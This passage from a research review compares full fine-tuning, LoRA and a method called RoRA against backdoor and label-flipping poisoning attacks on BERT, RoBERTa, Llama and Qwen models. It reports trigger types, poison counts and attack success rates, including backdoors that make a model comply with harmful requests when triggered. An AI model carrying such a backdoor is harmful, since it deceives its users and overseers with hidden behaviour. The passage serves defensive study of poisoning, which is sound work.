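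They tested this on BERT-large, a language model with about 340 million parameters, using six yes-or-no classification tasks. When an untargeted attack flipped labels at random, LoRA at rank 8 lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the poison rate rose. The gap was small for film reviews and larger for two tasks about questions. Against a backdoor triggered by a string of punctuation, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning by up to 30% on some tasks and about equally well on one.

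Accuracy on clean data was stable at every rank tested, from 4 to 512. Under label flipping, accuracy dropped markedly at ranks below a certain threshold, which was about 16 for film reviews. Resistance to the backdoor attack weakened as the rank rose. Lowering the rank to keep out backdoors may therefore reduce accuracy when some training labels are false.

Differences in learning rate complicate these comparisons, because Liang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for low-rank training than for high-rank training or full fine-tuning. A higher rate can make a model fit false labels faster, which might explain part of LoRA's weakness against untargeted poisoning. The higher rate is less likely to explain LoRA's resistance to backdoors, since higher rates made backdoors stronger in Granziol and Flynn's experiment.

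Further tests on BERT covered four other backdoor attacks. The table gives accuracy under attack, where higher means more resistant.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers that must appear together | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Trigger added without changing labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Trigger in the task instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| Writing style as trigger | 75.3% | 85.5% |

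LoRA gave much less protection to a generative model. Liang and colleagues used training data that was 2% poisoned to make the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Three attacks succeeded 91%, 93% and 87% of the time with full fine-tuning, and 85%, 89% and 85% with LoRA. The unrounded percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, which would make the differences six, four and two answers.

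*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* supports the finding about rank. With 25 poisoned examples, a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%. But the lower rank gave only modest protection when measured in poisoned examples. At rank 16, the backdoor worked 56% of the time with 19 poisoned examples, so halving the rank had about the same effect as removing six of the 25.

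Sun and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, worked far better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Both studies used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, so the learning rate alone can't explain why their results differ. But Sun and colleagues' attacks had no trigger, so the model didn't have to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones.

### Removing a backdoor that is already there

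LoRA is much worse at removing a backdoor already in the original weights. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) trained poisoned models further on clean data. LoRA often left attack success near 100%, while full fine-tuning sometimes reduced it substantially.

Many researchers had blamed the low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the update is too weak and partly points in the wrong directions. For a linear classifier that uses the weights W + sBA, the backdoor stops working once the scale s exceeds

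$$s^{*}=\frac{b}{c-t}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_{BA}}.$$

Here σ_W and σ_BA are the largest singular values of the original weights and the update, which measure how much each can stretch an input. The backdoor's strength is b, as a share of the most that W could produce. Similarly, c measures how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean inputs, and t how much the trigger can disturb that effect. (Luong and Chen define b as a minimum strength, but the result needs it to be the actual strength or a maximum.)

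If b = 0.5, c = 0.6, t = 0.1 and σ_W is 20 times σ_BA, the designer has to multiply the update by more than 20. In BERT and the similar model RoBERTa, σ_BA was far smaller than σ_W in every layer. Scaling up an ordinary LoRA update removed a backdoor from a LLaMA model once the scale was large enough, but very large scales also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

Their alternative, RoRA, makes three changes. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the original weights, so that the update has to learn more of the task itself, and it penalises updates that overlap with the main directions of the original weights. After training, it scales each layer's update until σ_BA equals σ_W. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

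| Model and task | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | rare word | 93.1%, 77.6% | 92.0%, 99.7% | 92.5%, 7.5% |
| BERT, product reviews | rare word | 90.5%, 43.2% | 89.5%, 92.6% | 88.7%, 2.7% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | sentence | 95.6%, 9.4% | 95.7%, 87.1% | 95.8%, 17.1% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | sentence | 85.7%, 98.3% | 82.4%, 99.8% | 79.4%, 74.9% |

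RoRA usually removed most of the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but on the grammar task it was six points less accurate than full fine-tuning, and the attack still worked three times in four. The method is also designed for clean fine-tuning data. LoRA may be slow to learn a new backdoor partly because its updates are small and weak, so strengthening them could help an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data instead, though Luong and Chen didn't test this.

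### Pruning

Pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, can remove a backdoor if the designer chooses the right weights. In the earlier example with three points, the parameters were (2, −12), where the 2 fits the honest data and the −12 is the backdoor. Deleting the smallest weights, a common way to compress networks, would remove the 2 and keep the backdoor. The designer could instead delete the weights that don't affect the model's output on clean inputs, which would remove only the −12.

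A real backdoor may share its weights with the model's normal task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* traced one to the middle and later layers of a Qwen model. Overwriting the output of one type of weight matrix in those layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. But those matrices also process every ordinary input, so a designer couldn't just delete them. To prune the backdoor, the designer would have to find the weights within them that matter only when the trigger is present.
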